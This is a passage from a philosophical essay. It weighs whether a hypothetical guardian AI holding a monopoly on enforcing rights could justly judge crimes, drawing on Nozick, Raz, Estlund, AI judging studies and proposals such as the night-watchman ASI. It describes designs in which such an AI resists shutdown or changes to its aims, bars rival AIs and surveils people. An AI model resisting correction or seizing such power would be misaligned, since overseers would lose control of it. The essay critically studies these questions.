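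| Run-off between the two leaders | 98 percent beats 80 percent by 5,500 to 4,500 | 98 percent |
| Every pair compared | 91 percent beats 80 percent by 6,000 to 4,000 and 98 percent by 6,500 to 3,500 | 91 percent |

If Rosa's evidence now makes it 85 percent likely that Sam robbed her, the court will punish him under the first way of counting and free him under the other two. All three give every voter one equal vote. The voters could hold another vote to choose a method, but if each group backs the one that favours its own standard, that vote will also split 4,000, 3,500 and 2,500.

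In practice, people rarely fight about how to count votes. Most follow the customary method for the same reason that they drive on the usual side of the road. Custom can therefore end this regress without coercion. It works best when people care more about having a settled method than about which one they have, but the 4,000 may stop feeling that way once they notice that the method determines who goes to jail.

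Somebody also has to decide who may vote. If only the agency's 9,900 clients can vote, the 100 independents have no more say than before. If everyone can, the clients may still vote 9,900 to 100 that an independent's word counts for less in court. Christiano would say the majority has no authority to do that, because a vote that publicly treats some people as inferiors undermines the equality that justifies voting. This limit is sensible, but the majority may deny that the rule treats anyone as an inferior, perhaps because independents really have lied more often, and then someone must judge whether the limit applies.

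Nozick would deny that a vote binds Rosa, since he thinks no one's rights depend on a majority. Later in the book he tells a story about a slave whose 10,000 masters gradually let him join their discussions and finally let him vote with them. He asks at what point the man stopped being a slave. The story is unfair to Waldron in one respect, because Waldron's voters are also subject to the decision, whereas the masters start out as owners. But it shows that one vote in 10,001 gives a person very little control over what happens to her.

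### Ending the regress without strength

Of these three ways of choosing a judge, only actual agreement ends the regress without overruling anyone who rejects the judge, and it does so only among those who agree. A public authority or a majority must either compel Rosa or let her keep using her own judgement if she denies that it is entitled to judge her.

Compelling her doesn't make strength the reason she ought to obey. A Kantian can say that she ought to obey because people need a common judge, and that guards are only the means of having one. He can add that a court is no use as a common judge if nobody can enforce its rulings, so it is fair to require that a candidate be able to keep order. That seems right, and it separates his view from the claim that the strongest party deserves to rule. But if the courts that use A and B are equally impartial, and the one with more guards wins, its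 strength has decided which standard Sam faces.

States don't remove the underlying disagreement either. Nozick mentions that the president of Yale doubted whether members of the Black Panthers, a militant Black political party, could get a fair trial in American courts. Nozick also asks whether an innocent man sentenced to death by a fair court may escape, and whether he may hurt someone to do it. He thinks nobody can leave every decision to a procedure and accept any result. He says that with suitable institutions, the problem need be no more pressing in a state of nature than under a state.

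He does describe, in a footnote, how someone might decide whether to resist. The moral benefits of an act must outweigh its moral costs, and its extra cost over any less costly alternative must not outweigh its extra benefit. Suppose a court wrongly clears Sam, and Rosa considers breaking into his house to recover her savings, with a benefit of 10 and a cost of 6. If she could appeal to Marta instead, with a benefit of 7 and a cost of 1, breaking in would add only 3 in benefit but 5 in cost, so she should appeal. If she can appeal only to the same biased court, with a benefit of 1 and a cost of 1, breaking in adds 9 in benefit and 5 in cost, so it passes the test.

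Nozick asks whether these calculations should include a person's chances of success, but he doesn't answer. If they should, strength matters again. Rosa would win only one in a hundred fights with the agency, so the benefit of fighting it over her savings falls from 10 to 0.1, while the agency's benefit from fighting her falls only from 10 to 9.9. Both may be equally convinced that they are right, but by this test Rosa should give in even if the only appeal was worthless. A good appeal gives her a reason to accept the court's ruling, and that reason would still hold if she had as many guards as the agency.

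## Weighing a guardian AI's claim to judge better

Rosa has a better reason to accept a court's rulings if it rarely makes mistakes than if it merely has more guards. Some writers on artificial intelligence have imagined a judge with both advantages. A guardian AI is an AI system, real or imagined, with a monopoly on enforcing a minimal framework of rights. Its defenders might claim that it has epistemic superiority, meaning that it is better than others at finding out the truth, here about guilt and the reliability of procedures. If they were right, they could tell Rosa, as the agency could not, that her method was worse than the guardian's however she weighed the two kinds of error, but they could say the same to Ines and everybody else.

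### From the Sysop to the night watchman

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described an early version in *Creating Friendly AI*. In his "Sysop Scenario", a single AI becomes the operating system of the solar system. People can do what they like with the matter they control, but the AI refuses commands such as turning that matter into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house. Yudkowsky argued that if many superintelligent AIs each ran a separate territory, one would sooner or later attack the rest, and that if every territory had perfect defences, nobody could rescue people whose rulers tortured them. He thought the case for the Sysop depended on such predictions and would fail if, for example, no single entity could be trusted with so much power.

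In 2011, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a more temporary guardian, a powerful but limited "AI Nanny" that would keep things under control while people worked out how to create more advanced AI safely. His *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* gives it mildly superhuman intelligence and powers of surveillance. According to the online entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that making a safe one would require solving most of the problems of making a fully benevolent AI.

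*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* describes an artificial superintelligence (ASI) named after the minimal state that Nozick defended. It would prevent invasions and large-scale bioterrorism but leave ordinary murders to national governments. In August 2026, Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* suggested putting such a system on every spacecraft that leaves the solar system to found a colony. The system would make the colonists respect property rights and stop them from destroying the universe or causing suffering on an enormous scale.

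These proposals rely mainly on the guardian's power to prevent disasters, not on its skill in deciding who committed a crime. The night watchman would warn a country preparing an invasion that it was bound to fail against a far stronger opponent. A guardian that judged Rosa and Sam would also need that skill. Its claim to judge better is what matters for Nozick's argument, because being stronger did not entitle the agency to stop Ines.

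### Why better judgment seems to help

Suppose a guardian convicts 0.5 percent of innocent people and acquits 5 percent of guilty ones. Among the 1,000 people in the earlier example, it punishes 2 innocent people and frees 30 guilty ones, compared with 8 and 180 for procedure A and 20 and 60 for procedure B. The guardian makes fewer errors of each kind than A or B, so anyone who thinks both kinds are bad should prefer it, whatever weight they give to each. If punishing one innocent person counts as ten times as bad as freeing a guilty one, the guardian's weighted total is 2 × 10 + 30 = 50, compared with 260 each for A and B.

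Even some people who set the ratio very high could accept the guardian. It punishes 570 guilty people and 2 innocent ones, or 285 guilty people for each innocent one. Franklin, who set the ratio at a hundred to one, would prefer no punishment to A, but he would prefer the guardian to no punishment. Maimonides, who set it at a thousand to one, would still prefer no punishment to the guardian.

This removes a serious weakness in the agency's position, which was that an agency using A and forbidding B imposed its own view of how bad each error is. The guardian could forbid both because a method with fewer errors of both kinds is available, the same reason anyone may forbid coin tossing. But that method would have to be available to Rosa as well as to Sam. If the guardian judged only its clients' complaints, Rosa would still have to choose between her own method and nothing.

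A guardian might also answer Locke's complaint that people favour themselves and their friends, since it would be neither the victim nor anyone's paid defender. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the legal scholar John Danaher reports Tal Zarsky's argument that automated decisions can protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias. Danaher doesn't endorse it, because programmers can build the same biases into a system, but he thinks careful programmers might reduce them.

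The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gives a reason for Rosa to defer to such a judge. On his "service" account of authority, one person has authority over another if the second person would better follow the reasons that already apply to him by obeying than by relying on his own judgment. Rosa has reason to punish whoever robbed her and nobody else. Suppose her evidence makes it 85 percent likely that Sam did it, and the guardian clears him. If its error rates hold for cases like hers, the probability that he is guilty falls to 0.85 × 0.05 ÷ (0.85 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.995), or about 22 percent. If the guardian convicts him, the probability rises to 99.9 percent. Either way, she is more likely to do what she has reason to do by following the verdict. Raz adds that a directive from such an authority replaces a person's own assessment. If Rosa sometimes let a hunch override the verdict, she would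 lose much of the benefit of having a better judge.

### When deferring helps

Raz's account supports less than a monopoly, because it depends on what the person who defers already knows. The philosopher Daniel Viehoff, in *Authority and Expertise* (2016), uses it to build the best case he can for obeying experts, and defines an expert relative to a particular person and subject. The guardian is an expert for Rosa, who didn't see the thief, but not for the man in Varden's kitchen example, who knows who attacked him. It isn't an expert for Sam either, so if he is innocent and the guardian convicts him, Raz's account gives him no reason to accept the verdict.

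Viehoff argues that people must also be able to tell reliably who the expert is. Suppose Rosa can use B, which is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases, or choose between two systems that each claim to be the guardian. The genuine one is right in 968 cases, while the other is no better than a coin toss and is right in 500. If she picks the genuine one with probability p, she will be right in 968p + 500(1 − p) cases on average, which is more than 920 only if p is above about 90 percent. If she can't tell the two apart that well, she should go on using B, even though the genuine guardian is better than B.

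Viehoff doubts that citizens with very different outlooks can identify experts in politics this reliably, or that they have reason to follow the same ones. An expert on who stole what should be somewhat easier to identify, because a confession or a hoard of stolen goods sometimes shows who was right.

He also separates the question of whom people must obey from that of who should hold an office. If a court has authority for some other reason, such as people's need for a common judge, its founders may consider accuracy when choosing who sits on it. Giving a guardian such an office seems the more promising way to use it. The public authority Varden favours could appoint it as investigator or judge, and Rosa's duty to accept the result would then come from the authority's claim on her, not from the guardian's skill.

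### If only the guardian may punish

Nozick's epistemic principle requires Rosa to investigate from the best feasible position, but he doesn't say for whom it must be feasible. This omission matters a great deal once there is a guardian, but less when all the investigators are human, because several careful people can be about equally well placed.

If the principle means the best position that anyone could reach, only the guardian is ever in that position. Everyone else would keep the natural right to punish but could never rightfully exercise it. That includes Rosa, Ines with her published method, the dominant agency, and a second AI that is slightly less accurate. A guardian that made only one error fewer than Ines in 10,000 cases would bar her as completely as one that made 500 fewer.

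The fairer reading requires only that a person be in the best position open to her. Rosa must then consult the guardian if she can, since doing so would improve her position. But she can consult it without leaving the punishment to it. If it examines her evidence, shares its own and agrees that Sam robbed her, she is in as good a position as it is, and the principle no longer forbids her to lock him up. The guardian's better judgment therefore supports a duty to consult it, but its monopoly on force needs some other justification.

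The guardian also has to share what it knows. If it kept its evidence to itself, it could keep everyone else in a worse position to judge, and then use that as its reason to forbid them to punish. People in Rosa's place could fairly reply that they would know as much as the guardian if it told them.

The rule of toleration faces a similar problem. People have to tolerate procedures close to their own because somebody stricter could object to theirs. That reason doesn't apply to the guardian, since nobody has a more accurate procedure. The test that lets it forbid A and B would also let it forbid procedures almost as good as its own. Suppose a second AI convicts 0.6 percent of innocent people and acquits 6 percent of guilty ones. On average it punishes 2.4 innocent people and frees 36 guilty ones, so it is worse than the guardian on both counts. Yet if punishing one innocent person counts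 as much as freeing ten guilty ones, its total is only 60, compared with 50 for the guardian and 260 for A and B.

It would be absurd to say that people wrong anyone by using a procedure this good. A better procedure gives them a reason to switch, but they may have reasons not to, such as not wanting one system to judge everybody. A defender of the guardian could repair the test by tolerating any procedure whose total comes close to the guardian's under some defensible weighting of the errors. That would allow the second AI but not the coin toss. The guardian's accuracy doesn't determine how close is close enough, so somebody would still have to decide that.

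The night-watchman proposal gives rivals much less freedom. The guardian would prevent anyone from building a comparably powerful AI, or would inspect such systems to make sure they won't do anything it would want to prevent. It would keep improving itself so that it could safely let others have more capable systems. The guardian resembles a dominant agency that makes a safe competitor submit to inspection, and what such a competitor is owed is unclear. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, Nozick never discusses how much compensation reliable agencies should get if a dominant one shuts them down because they haven't sufficiently proved their reliability.

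### Who chooses the standard of evidence

The guardian's figures of 2 and 30 depend on how much evidence it requires before it convicts. Somebody could change that requirement without making the guardian any better or worse at assessing evidence. In the table, the guardian from the example uses the middle setting, and the figures for the other two settings are also made up. In the totals, punishing one innocent person counts as much as freeing 1, 10 or 100 guilty people.

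| Method | Innocent people punished | Guilty people freed | Total at 1 | Total at 10 | Total at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian, lax setting | 8 | 6 | 14 | 86 | 806 |
| Guardian, middle setting | 2 | 30 | 32 | 50 | 230 |
| Guardian, strict setting | 0.4 | 120 | 120.4 | 124 | 160 |
| Procedure B | 20 | 60 | 80 | 260 | 2,060 |

Blackstone should want the middle setting and Franklin the strict one. People who think the two errors equally bad, as most of those in Garrett and Mitchell's surveys did, should want the lax one. If Franklin chooses the setting, people who think the errors equally bad would be better off with B, whose total by their standard is 80, compared with 120.4 for the strict guardian. So a guardian that is better than B at finding out who is guilty can still be a worse judge by Rosa's standard if somebody else chooses the setting.

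A defender can fairly say that the guardian makes the choice matter less. At ten to one, even its worst setting has a total of 124, less than half the total for A or B. Neighbours who disagree about the standard of evidence might be content with any of the three settings, especially if they could change it later.

But an average can also hide who suffers from the errors. Suppose that both of the innocent people whom the guardian convicts at the middle setting belong to a group of ten innocent people whose manner of speaking it misreads as evasive. It then wrongly convicts 20 percent of that group, four times B's average rate. If B is no more likely to convict them than other innocent people, they would be safer with B, even though the guardian convicts none of the other 390. Nozick in particular could not dismiss their complaint by pointing to the guardian's lower total of wrongful convictions,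 since he denies that other people's gains make up for what an innocent person loses.

Skill in finding facts also doesn't settle which acts to forbid. The night-watchman proposal favors having the guardian prevent a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, but acknowledges that China might agree to the system only if the rules made an exception for one. For unclear cases, it suggests that the guardian might simulate the agreement a chosen panel would reach, or follow a fair bargain among the world powers, weighted by their power. Under the second rule, the strongest parties would set the standard even with an impartial judge.

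### Estlund's question

A guardian might also know best how to weigh the two errors. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) grants that some people know better than others what a society should do, but denies that this gives them authority, meaning the moral power to impose duties on others by commanding them. He calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy, and asks the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows more about medicine than her patient, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

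Estlund holds that a justification for political power must be acceptable to every qualified point of view. Crazy and vicious views don't qualify, but some mistaken ones do. Even if the pope knows God's will, it doesn't follow that others may coerce atheists for reasons drawn from Catholic doctrine. Similarly, the guardian's accuracy would not justify its power over Rosa if she had reasonable doubts about it. Joe Bock's faith in tea leaves might not count as a reasonable ground for doubt, but Estlund doesn't give a complete list of what disqualifies a view. Viehoff notes that critics doubt whether there is a principled way to decide which views qualify.

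In an exchange with Estlund, the economist Bryan Caplan objected that majorities boss people around too. In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he says that "because I know best", when true, is a more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". This seems right, but a person who loses a vote had the same say as everyone else, whereas Rosa may have had no say in what the guardian does. Estlund accepts in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that there can be legitimate bosses, and denies only that knowing best is enough to make someone a legitimate boss.

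The blog post *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* discusses an argument by the philosopher Jason Brennan that avoids the fallacy. He holds that defenders of rule by the informed need only claim that incompetent people are not entitled to power over others, rather than that experts are entitled to it. This fits the ban on unreliable punishers well, because the guardian could stop Rosa from exercising power over Sam without claiming a right to rule her. But the argument works only against people who are incompetent, and Ines isn't incompetent just because a machine judges better than she does.

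Estlund's discussion of juries gives the guardian more support. He thinks a proper trial that ends in acquittal makes it wrong for others to punish the defendant privately, even if the jury was mistaken. Trials have this force, in his view, partly because they are better than chance at identifying the guilty. He accepts some private punishment where there is no adequate public system of justice. Once there is one, he argues, it binds anyone who would be wrong to refuse consent to it, because everyone has a duty to help solve the problem of having no public justice.

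A guardian might qualify as such a system. Estlund objects to government by the wise partly because it ranks some citizens above others, and a guardian would avoid that objection by ranking all of them below a machine. But the people who build the guardian and choose its settings are citizens too. If Rosa can reasonably suspect that they favoured the agency's clients, she can reject their system for the same reason she rejected the agency's court.

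### Why the guardian can't vouch for itself

Rosa could fairly ask where the figures of 0.5 and 5 percent came from. If the builders reply that the guardian reviewed its own verdicts, their test has the flaw that Jonathan Vogel described in *Reliabilism Leveled* (2000). In his example, a driver named Roxanne trusts her petrol gauge without knowing whether it works. Each time she looks at it, she believes the tank is as full as the gauge shows, and then notes that the gauge was right again. After many readings, she concludes that the gauge is reliable, although she has never checked the tank in any other way. People now call this reasoning bootstrapping.

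William Alston had already described the general problem in *Epistemic Circularity* (1986). An argument that a source is reliable is epistemically circular if a person has to rely on that source to accept the premises. Alston thought such an argument could still give someone good grounds for its conclusion if the source really was reliable. But an unreliable source can pass the same test. If Joe Bock checked his tea leaves only against the leaves themselves, he would find that they had always been right.

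The same mistake would distort the comparison between the guardian and its rivals. Suppose Ines uses B to investigate the same 1,000 cases, and she and the guardian never make a mistake in the same case. She makes 80 errors and the guardian makes 32, so they disagree 112 times. If the guardian treats its own verdicts as correct, it will find that Ines made 112 errors and that it made none, and it would seem to have excellent grounds for barring her.

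Figures such as 0.5 and 5 percent therefore can't come from this kind of review. A self-check can still reveal faults. If the guardian convicts Sam but acquits him when someone presents the same evidence in a different order, at least one of the verdicts was wrong. But passing such a check shows only that the guardian's verdicts are consistent.

Demanding that the guardian's defenders avoid circularity altogether would be unreasonable. Alston pointed out that people can't show that their senses are reliable without relying on them, yet nobody concludes that people should stop trusting their senses. Human courts don't avoid circularity either. But people can check one source against another, as when stolen goods turn up in someone else's cellar after a conviction, which suggests that the court convicted the wrong person.

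This check is possible only if people other than the guardian can investigate. In the example, Ines is less accurate than the guardian, but their 112 disagreements include all 32 of its errors, so anyone who investigated those cases thoroughly could find the errors. If the guardian barred her from investigating, its errors would stay hidden and its record would look better. It may have grounds to forbid her to lock people up, but that doesn't entitle it to forbid her to question witnesses and publish what she finds.

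### Verdicts that people can't follow

Other people might confirm that the guardian is accurate without understanding how it reaches a verdict. Danaher would still object, because he holds that legitimate public decisions must allow people to take part in them and understand them. He concludes that relying on complex algorithms threatens legitimacy because it reduces both participation and understanding. He is writing about public bodies that rely on algorithms, not about an AI that seizes control, but his argument applies even more clearly to a guardian.

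Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse in which a computer puts each item wherever there is space. The workers know that this saves room, but they can't find anything without the computer's directions. He fears that citizens will come to depend on computers for public decisions in the same way. He thinks that even when citizens know a system gives good results, they must be able to examine and challenge the factors it relies on, though they don't need to understand every detail.

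This asks for more than Nozick's right to information, which requires only enough to show that a procedure is reliable and fair. A well-tested guardian could meet that requirement without explaining why it convicted Sam. But if Sam is innocent, knowing that the guardian is almost always right doesn't help him show that it is wrong about him. If he learns that the verdict depends on the debt he paid, he can bring in the cousin who lent him the money. An explanation therefore gives him a chance to correct the verdict, which matters even to someone who cares only about accuracy.

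Danaher is pessimistic about the obvious remedies. Human reviewers may be unable to follow the system, and if only experts can follow it, people will have to trust the experts instead. Giving each citizen an AI assistant might not help either. He cites chess teams that pair people with computers, where a strong human player can be a disadvantage because he is too inclined to second-guess the computer. Sam might likewise do best by repeating whatever his assistant told him to say, without understanding any more than before.

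*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025), a reply to Danaher, argues that opacity makes a decision illegitimate not by itself but when it leads to violations of people's rights or of duties owed to them. Algorithmic decision-makers don't seem to be bound by such duties in the relevant way, so the paper concludes that critics need new grounds for calling rule by algorithms illegitimate. On Nozick's theory, they could find those grounds in the duties of the people behind the machine. An agency has only the powers its clients transfer to it, and a guardian presumably gets its powers from people in the same way. If those people would owe Sam an explanation for locking him up themselves, they can't escape that duty by having a machine do it.

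Much depends on whether the guardian is better at finding evidence or at weighing it. Suppose it works out that Sam buried Rosa's savings under his floor. Anyone can lift the boards and look, so neither Rosa nor Sam has to trust the guardian or understand how it knew where to search. But if it convicts him on the basis of a pattern across thousands of small clues, nobody else can check the conclusion in this way. A guardian that is mainly good at finding evidence would therefore answer Danaher's objection and much of Estlund's, as well as the problem of circularity.

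The guardian would find much more evidence if it watched everyone all the time, but the watching would itself be an intrusion. Forethought expects its nightwatchmen to need fairly extensive surveillance, perhaps of every large industrial site in a star system, and accepts that some people will find this incompatible with their idea of freedom or privacy. Watching industrial sites wouldn't reveal what is under Sam's floorboards, though. To catch thieves this way, a guardian might have to watch people's homes, and innocent people could object that they had given it no cause.

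### Terms that Rosa could accept

The guardian's better judgment would give Rosa a strong reason to bring her case to it if she could use it on the same terms as Sam, and if outsiders had measured both of its error rates in cases like hers. The people it binds would also need a fair say in the standard of evidence and the list of crimes. The guardian would have to give its reasons for each verdict in a form Sam could challenge, and leave others free to investigate.

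On those terms, the guardian could rightly stop Rosa from locking Sam up on a neighbour's description, because she would have a much better way of finding the thief and would lose only a little time by using it. The guardian could make Ines wait while it compared her evidence with its own, and pay her for the delay. If they agreed, the epistemic principle would give it no reason to stop her. If they disagreed, it could reasonably stop her if its record in such cases was far better than hers, but not if their records were close.

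The man in the kitchen would still have a complaint, because a guardian that found no evidence couldn't tell him from someone who was lying or mistaken. It might be right to stop him, since most people who claim such certainty can't prove it either. But the reason would then be that others can't verify what he knows, not that the guardian knows better.

People must also be able to correct or remove the guardian, because its judgment may not stay better than theirs. Thieves might learn how to deceive it, or its builders might introduce a fault in an update. The night watchman would resist any attempt to shut it down or change its aims except by a procedure fixed in advance, which would probably require a consensus of the major powers. That protects it from thieves and tyrants, but one major power that benefited from its errors could block any correction. A Nanny AI that handed over control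 at a set time would avoid permanent rule, though in the entry it hands control to another AI.

Forethought acknowledges this danger in its article. It calls sending out the nightwatchmen a "lock-in event", meaning a bad rule might become permanent, and warns that a fault shared by identical systems would affect every colony at once. Varying their designs would reduce that risk but make it more likely that at least one system was faulty. Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that the system would enforce only its narrow code. Such guarantees would keep the guardian from taking on new tasks but would not show that it convicts the right people.

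## Testing whether a guardian AI is reliable

The guardian in the earlier example convicts 0.5 percent of innocent people and acquits 5 percent of guilty ones. Suppose its builders are wrong and it convicts 6 percent of innocent people. Of the 400 innocent people accused, it then punishes 24 instead of 2. If punishing one innocent person counts as much as freeing ten guilty ones, its weighted error total is 24 × 10 + 30 = 270, which is worse than the 260 for procedures A and B. Rosa would then do better with either human procedure, but she couldn't tell this from watching the guardian decide a few cases. The guardian can't establish its own reliability, so somebody else has to measure its error rates.

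### How many innocent people it must clear

If a system convicts a share *r* of innocent people, the chance that it clears *n* of them in a row is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below *r*, a tester needs enough cases to bring this chance down to 5 percent. Rosa therefore needed 149 innocent people to rule out a rate of 2 percent. Confirming the builders' figure of 0.5 percent would take 598.

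How low the false conviction rate has to be depends on how bad people think each kind of error is. The table assumes that the guardian acquits 5 percent of the guilty. It gives the false conviction rate at which the guardian would tie with the best alternative, and the number of innocent people it must clear without an error to show that its rate is lower.

| One innocent person punished counts as | Best alternative | Rate at which the guardian ties | Innocent people it must clear |
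|---|---|---|---|
| 5 guilty people freed (Hale) | Procedure B | 6.5 percent | 45 |
| 10 (Blackstone) | A or B | 5.75 percent | 51 |
| 20 (Fortescue) | Procedure A | 3.9 percent | 76 |
| 100 (Franklin) | Punishing nobody | 1.4 percent | 209 |

So Franklin could reasonably remain unconvinced by a test that ought to satisfy Blackstone. Both would also want the guardian tested on guilty people, because a system that acquits everyone would pass any test that included only innocent people.

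Good systems can fail these tests too. If the guardian's true error rate is 0.5 percent, it has only a 47 percent chance of clearing 149 innocent people in a row. The testers could allow one mistake, but they would then need 236 cases to rule out an error rate of 2 percent or more, and the guardian would still fail about a third of the time. Builders who believe in their system should therefore want a large test.

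The calculation also assumes that the test cases resemble the real ones. In an earlier example, the guardian convicted two innocent people, both from a group of ten whose manner of speaking it misread. A fair sample of 149 innocent people would include about four members of that group. If the guardian convicts 20 percent of such people, it still has about a 41 percent chance of clearing all four. To show that its rate for this group is below 2 percent, testers would need 149 members of the group. They can't do this for every way of dividing a population, so somebody has to decide which groups to check.

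### Finding cases with known answers

Even 149 people known to be innocent are hard to find. Court records contain verdicts, and courts make mistakes that nobody discovers, as the study of American death sentences showed. If testers treated B's verdicts on the 1,000 people in the example as the correct answers, a perfect judge would score 92 percent, because B made 80 errors, and an exact copy of B would score 100 percent.

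Testers could use cases in which DNA or another person's confession later cleared a convict. But a court has already got these cases wrong, so they may be harder than usual, and a language model may have been trained on text that gives the outcomes of the famous ones. Testers could instead stage thefts and record who took what, but volunteers who face no punishment may not behave like frightened suspects. It would be best to use several kinds of case, since their weaknesses are different.

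Researchers who compare language models with human judges usually avoid the problem by giving the facts to both. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had considered in an earlier experiment. The four versions of the case differed in whether the defendant came across as sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Law students had responded the same way, whereas sympathy had influenced the judges. Posner and Saran tried rewording their instructions but could not make the model act more like the judges.

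The result doesn't establish whether the model or the human judges decide better. Locke worried that people favour their friends, so he would have liked a judge who ignores sympathy. But Posner and Saran, in a passage quoted in *I'll Be the Judge of That!* (Norton and Rapoport, 2025), suggest that departing from the rules may be a strength of human judges. If experience teaches judges when a rule would produce an injustice, a model that decides like a student may be the worse judge. A tester needs a view about how judges should decide before calling either pattern an error.

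Posner and Saran's follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, had a clearer measure of success. Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* describes the test case, in which a driver gives a friend a lift, the friend is hurt in an accident, and the judge must decide which place's law applies. The experimenters varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the law gave a fixed rule or a looser standard that calls for judgment. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, while 61 federal judges did so about half the time.

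That impressive result counts against the claim that machines can't apply law. It has little bearing on Rosa's case, though, because everybody in the experiment knew who had been driving, whereas the guardian would have to work out whether Sam was in the lane. In a lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner himself thought it unlikely that models would replace human judges soon.

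Other studies show how much a score depends on what the testers count. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested language models on the exam for membership of the Polish chamber that hears appeals about public contracts. They averaged 72 percent for factual correctness but less than 40 percent for legal reasoning. The examiners warned that the best answers, notably those from GPT-4.1, could look professionally drafted to non-experts. When language models marked the exam, their marks often differed from the official examiners'. These models are now old, and newer ones might well pass. But the warning still matters, because people bound by a well-written verdict may not notice its bad reasoning.

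Nobody knows the right answer for criminal sentences, so *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) uses the judges' average sentence as its benchmark. All the models came closer to that average than the judges did, and the study suggests that models with good instructions can sentence more accurately than people. It calls the benchmark conservative and argues that a model that does better on it must be closer to any plausible correct answer.

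Matching the average of judges' sentences doesn't show that a model's sentences are just. Suppose three judges give a thief 18, 24 and 30 months, and the just sentence is 12. The average is 24, so a model that says 24 gets a perfect score, while the judge who said 18 scores lower despite being closer to the just sentence. If judges as a group are too harsh, or too harsh on one kind of person, a model that copies their average will copy the fault. The study does give good evidence that models are more consistent than judges, which has some value for a defendant whose sentence would otherwise depend on which judge he gets.

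Testers can also look for faults without knowing the right answer, by changing something that shouldn't affect the verdict. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) uses language models of different abilities as advocates and gives each set of arguments to a wide range of judge models, which must name the party that should win. If a judge model favours whichever side has the better advocate, its verdicts depend partly on who could afford that advocate. Rosa would have good reason to ask for this test, since Sam's agency can spend far more on advocates than she can.

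### What a randomized trial can measure

Posner and Saran conclude in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) that AI should support human judges instead of replacing them. The Loomis case showed that a machine can be accurate without helping the judges who use it. Researchers can test whether it helps by giving judges its advice only in cases chosen at random.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and Imai (2024) did this in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* with the Public Safety Assessment, a score meant to help judges decide whether to release an arrested person before trial on a promise to return or to demand cash bail. A judge decides correctly by demanding bail only from people who would otherwise miss their court date or commit a new crime.

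When a judge demands bail, nobody sees what the person would have done without it. The random choice avoids part of this problem. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose judges handle 1,000 people without the score and 1,000 with it.

| | Released without bail | Of these, behave well | Of these, reoffend or miss court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 700 | 560 | 140 |
| Judge with score | 720 | 575 | 145 |

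With the score, judges wrongly release five more people, but they also release 15 more who behave well. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, both groups should contain about the same number who would behave well if released, so about 15 fewer of them face needless bail with the score. On balance the score prevents about ten errors, although nobody knows the total number of errors in either group.

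In the trial, the score did not make judges' decisions about cash bail more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues also concluded that decisions would get worse if the score or a language model replaced the judge. This comparison is harder to make because, when the machine would release someone from whom the judge demanded bail, no one can observe what that person would have done without bail. The researchers can therefore only calculate limits on how well the machine would have done.

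An earlier analysis of preliminary data, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found that the score had little overall effect on judges' decisions. It found signs that the score made judges more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter with men it rated as risky, which would widen an existing difference between the sexes. The score's recommendations also seemed too severe, unless a community regards missed court dates and new crimes as very serious.

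*Triage Score* (2026) extends the research with a second trial, in Utah. The researchers have all the information the judges had, including the sworn statements that explain each arrest. They can therefore estimate what would have happened if a judge had decided differently, by comparing defendants who looked alike to the judge but received different decisions.

All this work depends on outcomes that eventually become visible, such as whether a released man turns up in court. But if the guardian wrongly clears Sam of robbing Rosa, the error may never become visible. A randomized trial could still show whether judges who consult the guardian reach different verdicts, but without cases where the truth is known, it couldn't show whether those verdicts are better.

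### One judge for every case

Human judges make different mistakes. Suppose each of three judges has a 5 percent chance of convicting an innocent man, and their errors are independent. If two of them must agree before he is punished, the chance of a wrongful conviction falls to 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7 percent. Three copies of the guardian would not give this protection, because if one misreads the man's evidence, the others will probably misread it in the same way, and the chance stays near 5 percent.

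Human judges aren't fully independent of one another either, since they attend the same schools and share prejudices. But when a single system decides every case, its decisions aren't independent at all. If it wrongly treats witnesses as unreliable because they can't remember dates, it will do so in every court in the territory, and an appeal will only repeat the error. A thief who discovers how to deceive it can use the same trick each time.

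Shared errors also weaken tests. Suppose testers write 15 stories about innocent suspects and produce 150 test cases by changing the names and places. If the guardian treats every version of a story alike, they have run only 15 separate tests, and 15 clean results rule out only false conviction rates above 18 percent. To run 150 separate tests, they need cases that differ in ways that might cause the guardian to make mistakes.

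They weaken checks by other investigators as well. Ines could expose all the guardian's errors only because the two never made a mistake in the same case. Suppose instead that 20 of the guardian's 32 errors are also among her 80. She and the guardian then disagree in 72 cases, and the guardian is wrong in only 12 of them. Nobody has a reason to reopen the 20 cases that both got wrong. A second AI trained on much the same text might share even more of the guardian's errors, so agreement between the two AIs would be weaker evidence than it appears.

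To find shared errors, testers would have to investigate some cases where everyone agreed. They could pick verdicts at random and have people look for evidence that neither the guardian nor Ines had used. This is slow and expensive, but a small random sample would be more informative than many cases in which the guardian had checked itself.

Each update reopens the question of whether the guardian is reliable. If the builders retrain it to fix one fault, its results for the 149 people it cleared before are evidence only about the old version. Testers can rerun the old cases, but the builders may have trained the new version on them, in which case passing is weak evidence that it is reliable.

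### Cheating and recognizing a test

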